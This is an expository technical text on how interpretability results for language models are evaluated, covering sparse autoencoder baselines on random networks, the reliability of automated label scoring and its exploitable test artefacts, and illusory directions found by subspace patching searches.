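The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 bits if it is active on only one token and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight. In the random networks, entropy tended to be low because latents responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, it rose from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. These are the latents one hopes to find, but an average label score gives them no more weight than latents for a single word such as "Stark".

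Label scores also did not reflect a fault in some SAEs. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active latents per input. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their labels scored about as well as before.

### Real structure in a random network

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network might give good latents. One is that the text already has sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few feature directions:

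x = Dz

Here the columns of D are the directions and z says how strongly each feature is present, with most entries zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The result is a sum of the same few features with new directions, the columns of WD. An SAE that finds those directions has recovered real information about the text, because its latents indicate which words or other features were present. A researcher would be mistaken only if she took the latents for concepts that the network learned.

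The other possible reason is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing artificial data, made from 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five features active at a time, with pure noise of the same mean and variance. An SAE needed far fewer active latents to describe the artificial data than to describe the noise. The difference nearly disappeared after both passed through a small random network. The random network made even noise look sparse, so an SAE can look successful on its output without finding anything that was in the input.

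Heap and colleagues leave open which reason matters more in random transformers. The control supports the first reason, at least for label scores. Passing noise through a network may make it easier to reconstruct, but if words have no consistent vectors, nobody can write a label that predicts when a latent is active.

### How many known features an SAE finds

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them, with slightly varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, matching the data. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used about twice as many features as dimensions. This one used 32 times as many, which is closer to how researchers use SAEs on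 language models.

They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. It is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly.

In the easier setting, every feature was active equally often. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents for a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, found 3 of the 3,200. JumpReLU, where each latent learns its own activation threshold, and the Matryoshka design did about as badly. Yet these three designs all explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained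 enough information to find the features, so the task itself can't explain why the other designs failed.

In the harder setting, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million. This uneven spread is more like that of language. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

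An SAE that recovered only the most common 9% of features would cover about 59% of all feature activity, and one that recovered the most common 43% would cover almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activations fairly well without most of the features. In this test, explained variance didn't distinguish a dictionary with 43% of the features from one with 7%.

Independent features are a simplification, so Korznikov and colleagues also used an existing benchmark with correlated features. TopK again recovered features best, and the others again did much worse than you'd expect from their reconstructions. But TopK didn't keep this advantage in the next experiment, which used a real language model.

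### Random directions in a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. They trained three restricted SAEs for comparison:

- In the frozen decoder, every direction is random and stays fixed. Only the encoder learns.
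- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to are random and fixed. The activation thresholds and the directions can still learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The table gives averages over three runs of the BatchTopK design.

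| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a concept, such as sentiment or a person's profession, from the one or five latents that best distinguish it. Guessing scores 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers swap latents between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

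Korznikov and colleagues also scored labels, on a test where guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen SAE got about 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, as well as on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72).

Those three comparisons don't all use the same baseline. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen one, which is weaker at probing. The researchers also tried two ways of drawing the random starting values and used the better one for each baseline. These choices are reasonable for their purpose, because one baseline is enough to show that an SAE can score well on a metric without full training. But no restricted SAE matched the trained one on every metric. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs,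 the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, and its directions are much less random than the name suggests. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length one. The rule allows training to move the latent to

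d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, as required, and 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent can end up about 29 times closer to a feature than chance would put it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. They are right, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature may be good enough for probing and editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on the loose limit. But the 0.73 should not be described as the score of random directions. The fully frozen decoder, which scored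 0.55, is a better example of those.

The interpretability comparison has a similar weakness. Label scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. With the frozen encoder, whose activation patterns are random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So the results show that a latent can have a good label even if its direction is partly random, which matters to anyone who wants to steer the model along that direction. They don't show that latents with random activation patterns are as easy to label as trained ones.

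The editing scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. An edit that changes nothing preserves all the other facts but fails to change the intended one, so it should score about 0.5. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, trained or not. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. A close match between trained and frozen SAEs in those layers may only mean that neither could edit much. The comparison in Gemma's layer 12 is better evidence because the trained SAE's edits clearly had an effect there.

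The probing result, in which a frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained SAE, is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of latents will match any concept by chance. Unlike the match with gratitude in 100 texts, these matches needn't vanish on new texts. If a random direction correlates with sentiment, it will also do so on new reviews, so held-out examples will confirm the match. To find out how easily such matches arise, a researcher has to search a random dictionary of the same size.

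### Four ways an explanation can fail

Because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as statistical estimates, it asks researchers to say what an explanation is supposed to predict, which explanations they considered and how they measured error, and to report the uncertainty. In symbols, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

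One possible question is what the network would output if someone switched off a particular neuron. D measures how far apart the two answers are. The paper uses this to separate four kinds of failure that people often group together.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Does a random baseline catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the seed or an uncorrected search | Partly |
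| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind has a large error | No |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations have equally small errors | No |
| Mismatch of quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Often |

The salmon result is an example of estimation error. A random baseline detects the part of this error that comes from searching, provided the researcher repeats the search on the null model. It doesn't show whether the explanation would change with a new seed or another sample of text. To test that, she has to rerun the analysis on the real network.

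An explanation can beat a random baseline and still be misspecified, because the baseline may be low. Suppose a circuit accounts for 20% of a network's behaviour and circuits in random networks never account for more than 5%. The result is statistically significant, but the explanation misses 80% of the behaviour. Reporting the remaining error would reveal this.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem and gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output still equals X and concludes that the network works through A. Another switches off A and concludes that it works through B. Both circuits reproduce the output, and so does the circuit containing A and B. A random network would do worse than any of them, so all three pass a comparison with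 random networks. Telling them apart requires other experiments. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B can't explain. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A. In a large network, it may be very hard to know which experiment to run.

Random baselines help most when researchers measure one thing and claim another. Reading a property from a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network computes it, though researchers are often tempted to report that it does. If the probe does as well on a random network, the property was probably already available in the input. If it does better on the trained network, training has made the property easier to read, but the baseline can't show whether the network uses it.

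### What follows for a single latent

If a metric gives random and trained networks similar scores, a researcher can't use it to tell whether a latent reflects something the network learned or only the text. Suppose 80% of a trained network's latents pass some test of their labels, and 78% of a random network's latents do too. Passing the test then favours the first explanation over the second by only 80 to 78.

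This doesn't mean the trained network's latents are meaningless. The same 80% could consist entirely of latents like the one for "Stark", or include thousands that respond to abstract ideas expressed in many different words. The test has failed because it gives the same result in both cases. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs capture nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

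SAE researchers have mostly responded by questioning the metrics too. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results on random transformers but thought the labelling procedure partly explained them. This summary is second-hand, but it fits Paulo and Belrose's later point, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), that a label score combines the quality of the label with the interpretability of the latent. A latent could score badly because the language model described it badly, so an average score may hide real differences between trained and random networks.

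Noise in the metrics could also hide differences between trained and frozen SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and recommends abandoning two of them. It finds that the other metrics also have problems with noise and with distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones. Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from SAEBench. A metric that can hardly separate a good SAE from a mediocre one will also have trouble separating a trained SAE from a frozen one, whatever the trained one has learned.

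A researcher who wants to defend a particular latent therefore needs a test that the null model would fail. She could look for concepts that can't be identified from individual words, which a random network is unlikely to yield. She could also test the latent's effect on the output, as Templeton and colleagues did when they made Claude describe itself as a bridge. A random transformer can't serve as the comparison for that test, because its output is nonsense whatever she does to it. A frozen SAE on the trained network works better. She can push the model by the same amount along the frozen SAE's directions and see how often one of them also produces the behaviour its label predicts.

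## Testing explanations on held-out examples

Researchers can test a label by using it to predict a latent's activations on text that wasn't used to write it. A dictionary can have millions of latents, so language models usually both write the labels and make the predictions. These tests expose labels that fitted their first examples by luck. But the test examples can contain clues that make the activations predictable without the label, and the same latent can get a very different score on another sample.

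### How a language model scores a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, based on texts that strongly activated the neuron. It then used the label to estimate how active the neuron was on every token of ten held-out texts, without seeing the actual activations. Five of these texts contained some of the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were random.

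This method is called simulation. Its score is the correlation between the real activations aₜ and the predicted ones pₜ over all the tokens t in the ten texts:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² )

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves r unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right, not the scale or offset.

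Because the sums run over all the texts together, a simulator can score above zero just by identifying which texts activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active at strength 1 on half the tokens of five texts and inactive in five others of the same length. Predicting 1 throughout the five active texts and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.58, without any information about which words matter. If the neuron is active on only one in every 64 tokens of the active texts, the same prediction gives a correlation of 0.09.

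Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs an estimate for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed two tests that need less in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, the scorer reads a label and a short excerpt and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer classifies them as fitting the label or not. The marks are on tokens where the latent is active if the excerpt activates it, and on arbitrary tokens otherwise.

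A common score for both is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating excerpts accepted + share of non-activating excerpts rejected)

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would give it 0.8 on a test with 20 activating excerpts and five others.

### Confident labels that were often wrong

About 1,700 of the GPT-2 XL neurons had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) picked 300 of these neurons at random and checked whether each one activated on all the text its label described, and only on that text.

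To find cases where a label wrongly predicts activity, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. To find activity that the label misses, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

The average precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on 36% of the phrases that fit their labels. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the observed activity was on words outside the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so the real labels did carry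 information.

The simulation score missed these errors because its random texts rarely include the cases that would reveal them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does. The label can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of its two years.

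The recall figure is a little unfair to the labels, because the researchers counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that labels scoring above 0.8 account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The precision figure is stronger evidence against the labels, because a neuron that doesn't activate at all on "Thursday" isn't a detector of weekdays. Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. The simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes the weak correlation less surprising, but a researcher still couldn't have found the better labels by choosing the highest scores.

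### Answering without the label

Even a good score may have little to do with the label. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could pass existing tests while ignoring the label. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels for latents and the tests language models have taken on them.

Chen studied 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. The typical activating excerpt has 17 tokens, and the software cuts it so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth, in the middle. This was true of 91.3% of the activating excerpts. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum activation, so the middle token nearly always gets a mark. In the non-activating excerpts, the software picks the tokens to mark at random, but it restarts its random number generator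 from the same value each time, so the marks land in the same places in every excerpt and almost never in the middle.

The rule "answer yes if the middle token has a mark" gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on these tests. The language models, which had the label, averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software and had to infer which version had produced the tests. If the marks on non-activating excerpts actually fell in different random places each time, the rule would score 0.880. With an average of 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, the middle token would be marked about 21% of the time, and the rule would get those excerpts wrong. The rule would still have a higher average than the language models but would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 tests.

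A rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on this assumption. Non-activating excerpts all get the same number within a test, and it is usually larger than the number on activating excerpts (3.6 against 1.9 on average). Rejecting every excerpt with that number of marks scores 0.969. Chen found similar clues elsewhere:

| Test | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Language models' score |
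| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 latents | Accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 latents | Reject the usual number of marks for non-activating excerpts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 Gemma-2-2B latents | The same | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row uses data from Bills and colleagues, whose files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 couldn't have used the order of the texts because it never saw it.

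The fuzzing scorers could see the marks, but there is little evidence that they followed them. For 50 latents, Chen found 16 excerpts per scorer on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models got 14, 14 and 15 of them right. Sixteen excerpts is a very small sample, and the models may have used the number of marks, since they did somewhat better on latents where that number was more informative.

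Chen also did not show that the clues change which latents score best. He rescored 49 latents with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's average simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on passages cut at random places from web pages. The passages also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the fall may have other causes. The two rankings of the latents correlated at 0.73. Before the analysis, Chen had decided to call the clue harmful if the scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts followed the position of the peak more closely than they followed the new scores. They did not. But when he tried this criterion on artificial rankings, it detected a distortion only when position made up at least 60% of the mixture, so he could have missed a smaller one.

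The clues are a bigger problem when researchers train a scorer on such data. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia excerpts scored 0.526 on latents it hadn't seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The model trained with labels scored only 0.193 on the randomly cut passages.

Chen also found a simpler fault in delphi, a widely used scoring program from the research group EleutherAI. The program uses the same random seed to pick the examples for writing a label and the examples for testing that label. As a result, for every latent Chen checked, the 50 test examples included 10 that the explainer had been given to write the label.

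### Scoring the same latent again

If a score measures something about a latent, it should stay roughly the same when a researcher draws another sample of examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss language model. They kept the scoring model the same and rescored latents after changing one thing at a time: the sample of activating examples, the corpus, the model that wrote the label, or the wording of the label.

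They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

R = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

R is 1 if every latent always keeps its score. By the usual convention, a value below 0.5 means poor reliability. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

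| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label barely changed its simulation and detection scores, which is how a test of meaning should behave. But drawing new examples from the same corpus changed both scores so much that the ten best latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets would. With 250 latents, two random sets of ten would share 0.4 latents on average.

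A low R can come from a noisy test or from latents that are all about equally easy to label, since there are then few lasting differences to find. A latent can also score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it responds differently to them. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4. Both are large collections of general text, yet the ten latents with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped even less than chance predicts.

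van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a comparison of two SAE designs on one corpus and one sample can't reliably credit a difference in scores to the designs. This is right about the corpus, since changing it moved Pythia's average simulation score between 0.57 and 0.71. Sampling noise is less of a problem for such comparisons, because it mostly cancels in an average over hundreds of latents. It doesn't cancel for someone who wants to know whether one particular label is right.

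That person can average over several samples. By a standard formula, the average of k independent samples has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Reaching 0.75 would take about 14 samples for Pythia's detection score, which has R = 0.18, and about six for its fuzzing score. Averaging can't make the simulation score more reliable, because its estimated R is zero.

### Designing a better test

The examples used to write a label and those used to test it should come from different documents, because two excerpts from one document often share a topic and whole phrases. If a researcher writes several labels and keeps the one that scores best, she needs a third set of documents to score it, because the best score on a small test is partly luck. When Chen compared alternative labels for the same latents, the best label differed between two halves of the same small test set for 25–31% of latents.

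Both sets should cover the full range of activations. For the "puppies" latent from the hedging example, all the strongest examples contain puppies, but three quarters of the inputs that activate it don't. If the scorer applies the label "puppies" perfectly, the label gets a balanced accuracy of 1 on the strongest examples, but ½ × (0.25 + 1), or about 0.63, on a sample of all activating inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports significantly better scores when the explainer saw examples from the whole range instead of only the strongest ones.

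The non-activating examples should include near misses. For example, the earlier latent whose top texts were all contract clauses containing "shall" might respond to that word alone. In that case, if nearly every "shall" in the corpus is in a contract and 2% of random excerpts are legal text, the wrong label "legal prose" scores ½ × (1 + 0.98) = 0.99. If half the non-activating excerpts are instead contract clauses without "shall", it scores ½ × (1 + 0.49) ≈ 0.75. The label "the word *shall*" scores 1 on both tests.

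*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 latents from each image-model SAE on pairs of images that the network represents similarly but that activate the latent very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the image with the stronger activation. Given only a written label, it was right for 59–63% of pairs of birds or cars and 71–74% of pairs of everyday images, where guessing would get 50%. When it saw strongly activating images instead of a label, adding some weakly activating ones for contrast raised its accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points.

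Near misses help only if somebody thinks of including them. For the earlier neuron that responds to citations or Korean text, nobody would think of Korean as a near miss for "citations". A second corpus in other languages and styles would show that this explanation is incomplete, as a second corpus did for BERT's neuron 221. The researcher should draw several samples from each corpus to tell real differences between the corpora from sampling noise.

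A researcher can also have a language model write new texts that fit the label and see whether they activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in Gemma-2-9B with the plausible Neuronpedia label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about an HTML button, written from this label, didn't activate the latent at all. A text written from the paper's own label, about the Dart programming language, activated it strongly.

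He and colleagues also trained their explainer to prefer labels whose texts activate the latent, and its labels did better on this kind of test than Neuronpedia's default ones. But the training rewards only the single strongest activation from a few texts. A label can earn this reward by listing many specific terms when only one of them matters, or by describing half of what the latent responds to. Success on such a test is therefore weaker evidence for a label when the explainer was trained to pass it.

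To find out whether the label contributes anything, the researcher can repeat the test on the same examples with a label from another latent. On Chen's randomly cut passages, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with these shuffled labels, so it was clearly using the real ones. Shuffling only shows whether this scorer relies on clues in the test other than the label. The researcher should also report the best score that any rule can get without the label, which shows how much another scorer could gain from those clues.

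Some clues are easy to remove. Cutting passages at random places hides the position of the peak. For fuzzing, the researcher can copy the marks from a randomly chosen activating excerpt onto each non-activating one. The marks then have the same distribution in both groups, so any rule that uses only the marks is expected to accept the same share q of each, and its expected balanced accuracy is ½ × (q + 1 − q) = 0.5. Chen worked out this fix but didn't build a test with it.

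### A test with separate articles

Delisle and Tan (2026) used several of these precautions in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Massive activations are huge values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. In many models, they put most of the variation in a layer along a single direction. Each SAE training run tends to rebuild this direction from a different group of latents, and removing one of these latents can do a lot of damage because it upsets the balance among them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

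To test whether these latents could be labelled, Delisle and Tan wrote labels from one set of Wikipedia articles and scored them on another. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, took turns as the explainer, which wrote the labels, and the scorer, which used them to rate excerpts. The explainer received up to ten of each latent's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The test had up to 50 activating excerpts from across the range, 50 random non-activating ones, and up to 50 near misses in which a latent with a similar direction was active. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random activating excerpt above a random non-activating one, and guessing would give 0.5.

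The near misses made the test much harder. When Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, the score for randomly chosen latents in ordinary SAEs, averaged over eight models, fell from 0.79 with random non-activating excerpts to 0.68 with near misses.

In GPT-2, labels for the 100 latents that did the most damage when removed scored only 0.47 against random excerpts, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen latents. When the researchers trained an SAE without the dominant direction, labels for its most damaging latents scored 0.73. So a latent can matter a great deal to the reconstruction without having a describable meaning. However, the size of the gap depended on which models wrote and scored the labels. With Mistral writing and Qwen scoring, the same 100 latents scored 0.67. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, removing the dominant direction lowered the scores for the most damaging latents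 instead.

The excerpts ended at the token in question whether or not the latent was active on it, so the token's position didn't reveal the answer. The length of the excerpts might have revealed it, because a latent that responds to the first token of a text has excerpts containing only that token. All the articles came from Wikipedia, so a latent that also responds to computer code could keep a label that doesn't mention code.

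### What a good prediction leaves open

Balanced accuracy counts activating and non-activating examples equally, although real latents are usually inactive. Suppose a latent is active on one excerpt in a thousand, and a scorer using its label predicts activation on 90% of activating excerpts and 5% of the others. The balanced accuracy is 0.925. But in a thousand ordinary excerpts, the scorer will predict activation on about 50 where the latent is inactive and, on average, 0.9 where it is active, so about 98% of its positive predictions will be wrong.

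Even a perfectly accurate label may describe the text more than the network, since latents from random networks can have accurate labels too. The network also may not use the property that the label names. Huang and colleagues used patching to test whether it does. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

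They ran these tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, which about 27% of the labels mention. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently each could be linked to it from its label, then patched larger and larger shares of the ranking. On most tasks, patching neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as patching random ones. The exception was numbers, where patching the chosen neurons had a somewhat larger effect.

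Patching worked when the researchers instead chose neurons by how selectively they were active on the relevant words in the test prompts. The top 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the concepts passed through these neurons, and the labels had been attached to the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found no task where patching a single neuron changed the answer, but this is weaker evidence against a label because a network can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons.

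A good score on held-out examples also can't justify choosing a latent to explain a particular output. In the mushroom example, the label "decay" could be accurate even if decay had nothing to do with why the network answered "poisonous".

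## Searching a network for a mechanism that reproduces the answer

Interventions such as patching are better evidence for an explanation than a good label, but they lose much of that advantage when a search program chooses the intervention because it produces the desired output. There are so many ways to change a network that the search can find one that works in a part that normally has nothing to do with the answer.

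### Two names and a bottle of milk

Much of the evidence comes from a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt opens with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The network should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than 99% of such prompts, and at its average margin the right name is about 33 times as likely.

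In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how the network does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and send a signal not to attend to that position. Heads in layers 9 to 11 receive the signal, attend to the other name and copy it. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Layer 8 also contains an MLP layer, a block of 3,072 neurons, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

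Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched both places for a single direction that carries the position signal. To patch a direction v of length one, a researcher changes only the activation's value along v and leaves the rest alone:

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Here h_B is the activation on the current prompt and h_A is the activation on the other one. To find v, they used Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search. This method adjusts v by gradient descent, using only the network's output, until patching makes the network answer as if the two names had been swapped.

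### A direction made of two useless halves

An example with two neurons shows how such a search can go wrong. Suppose a layer's first neuron is 1 if the unrepeated name comes first and −1 if it comes second, but this neuron has no effect on the rest of the network. The second neuron is always 0, though the network would add twice any other value to the output. The signal the network actually uses, also 1 or −1, bypasses the layer. If the output is positive, the network copies the first name, and if it is negative, the network copies the second.

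The researcher runs a prompt with the unrepeated name second, so the layer's activation is (−1, 0) and the output is −1. She then patches in values from a prompt with the unrepeated name first, where the activation is (1, 0).

| What she patches | Layer's activation afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The second neuron | (−1, 0) | −1 |
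| Both neurons | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The direction (0.707, 0.707) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The separate path | (−1, 0) | 1 |

Along the diagonal direction, the two prompts have the values 0.707 and −0.707, which differ by 1.414. Patching therefore adds 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1) to the activation and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The difference between the prompts comes from the first neuron, and the effect on the output comes from the second. The network doesn't produce (0, 1) on either prompt, but the patch changes the answer exactly as patching the real signal does. A search that measures only the output therefore can't distinguish the two patches.

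Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small can contain many disconnected directions, because its 3,072 neurons write to the residual stream through only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later.

The table gives their results for the real network. The middle column shows how much of the network's preference for the right name the patch removed on average. This preference is the difference between the two names' logits (the scores that the network turns into probabilities). A value above 100% means that the patched network prefers the wrong name on average.

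| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

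The MLP direction behaves much like the diagonal. Patching it alone has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect depends on a component that the network can't use, and patching the whole layer does nothing useful. The residual stream direction passes these checks.

Held-out examples did not expose the problem. The MLP direction also worked on prompts whose names, objects, places and sentence templates differed from those used in the search, so it was not just overfitted to the search prompts. In a null model, where the researchers replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. The search evidently doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

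They found the same pattern with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even though patching the whole layer had almost no effect. A popular technique edits facts by making a small change to one layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35, such an edit had nearly the same effect as intervening on a single direction, and that intervention stopped working when the direction's disconnected part was removed. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. Other researchers had already observed this but didn't know why it happened.

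### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that reasonable explanations fail the same test, and that the experiments found little to explain.

Their first argument uses the toy network above but counts the separate path as a third neuron in the layer. Everyone agrees that this neuron, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the real signal. But the output is 2 × the second neuron plus the third, so it depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1). The part of (0, 0, 1) along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone moves the output from −1 to −0.6, only 20% of the way to 1, so the test classifies the right direction as an illusion too.

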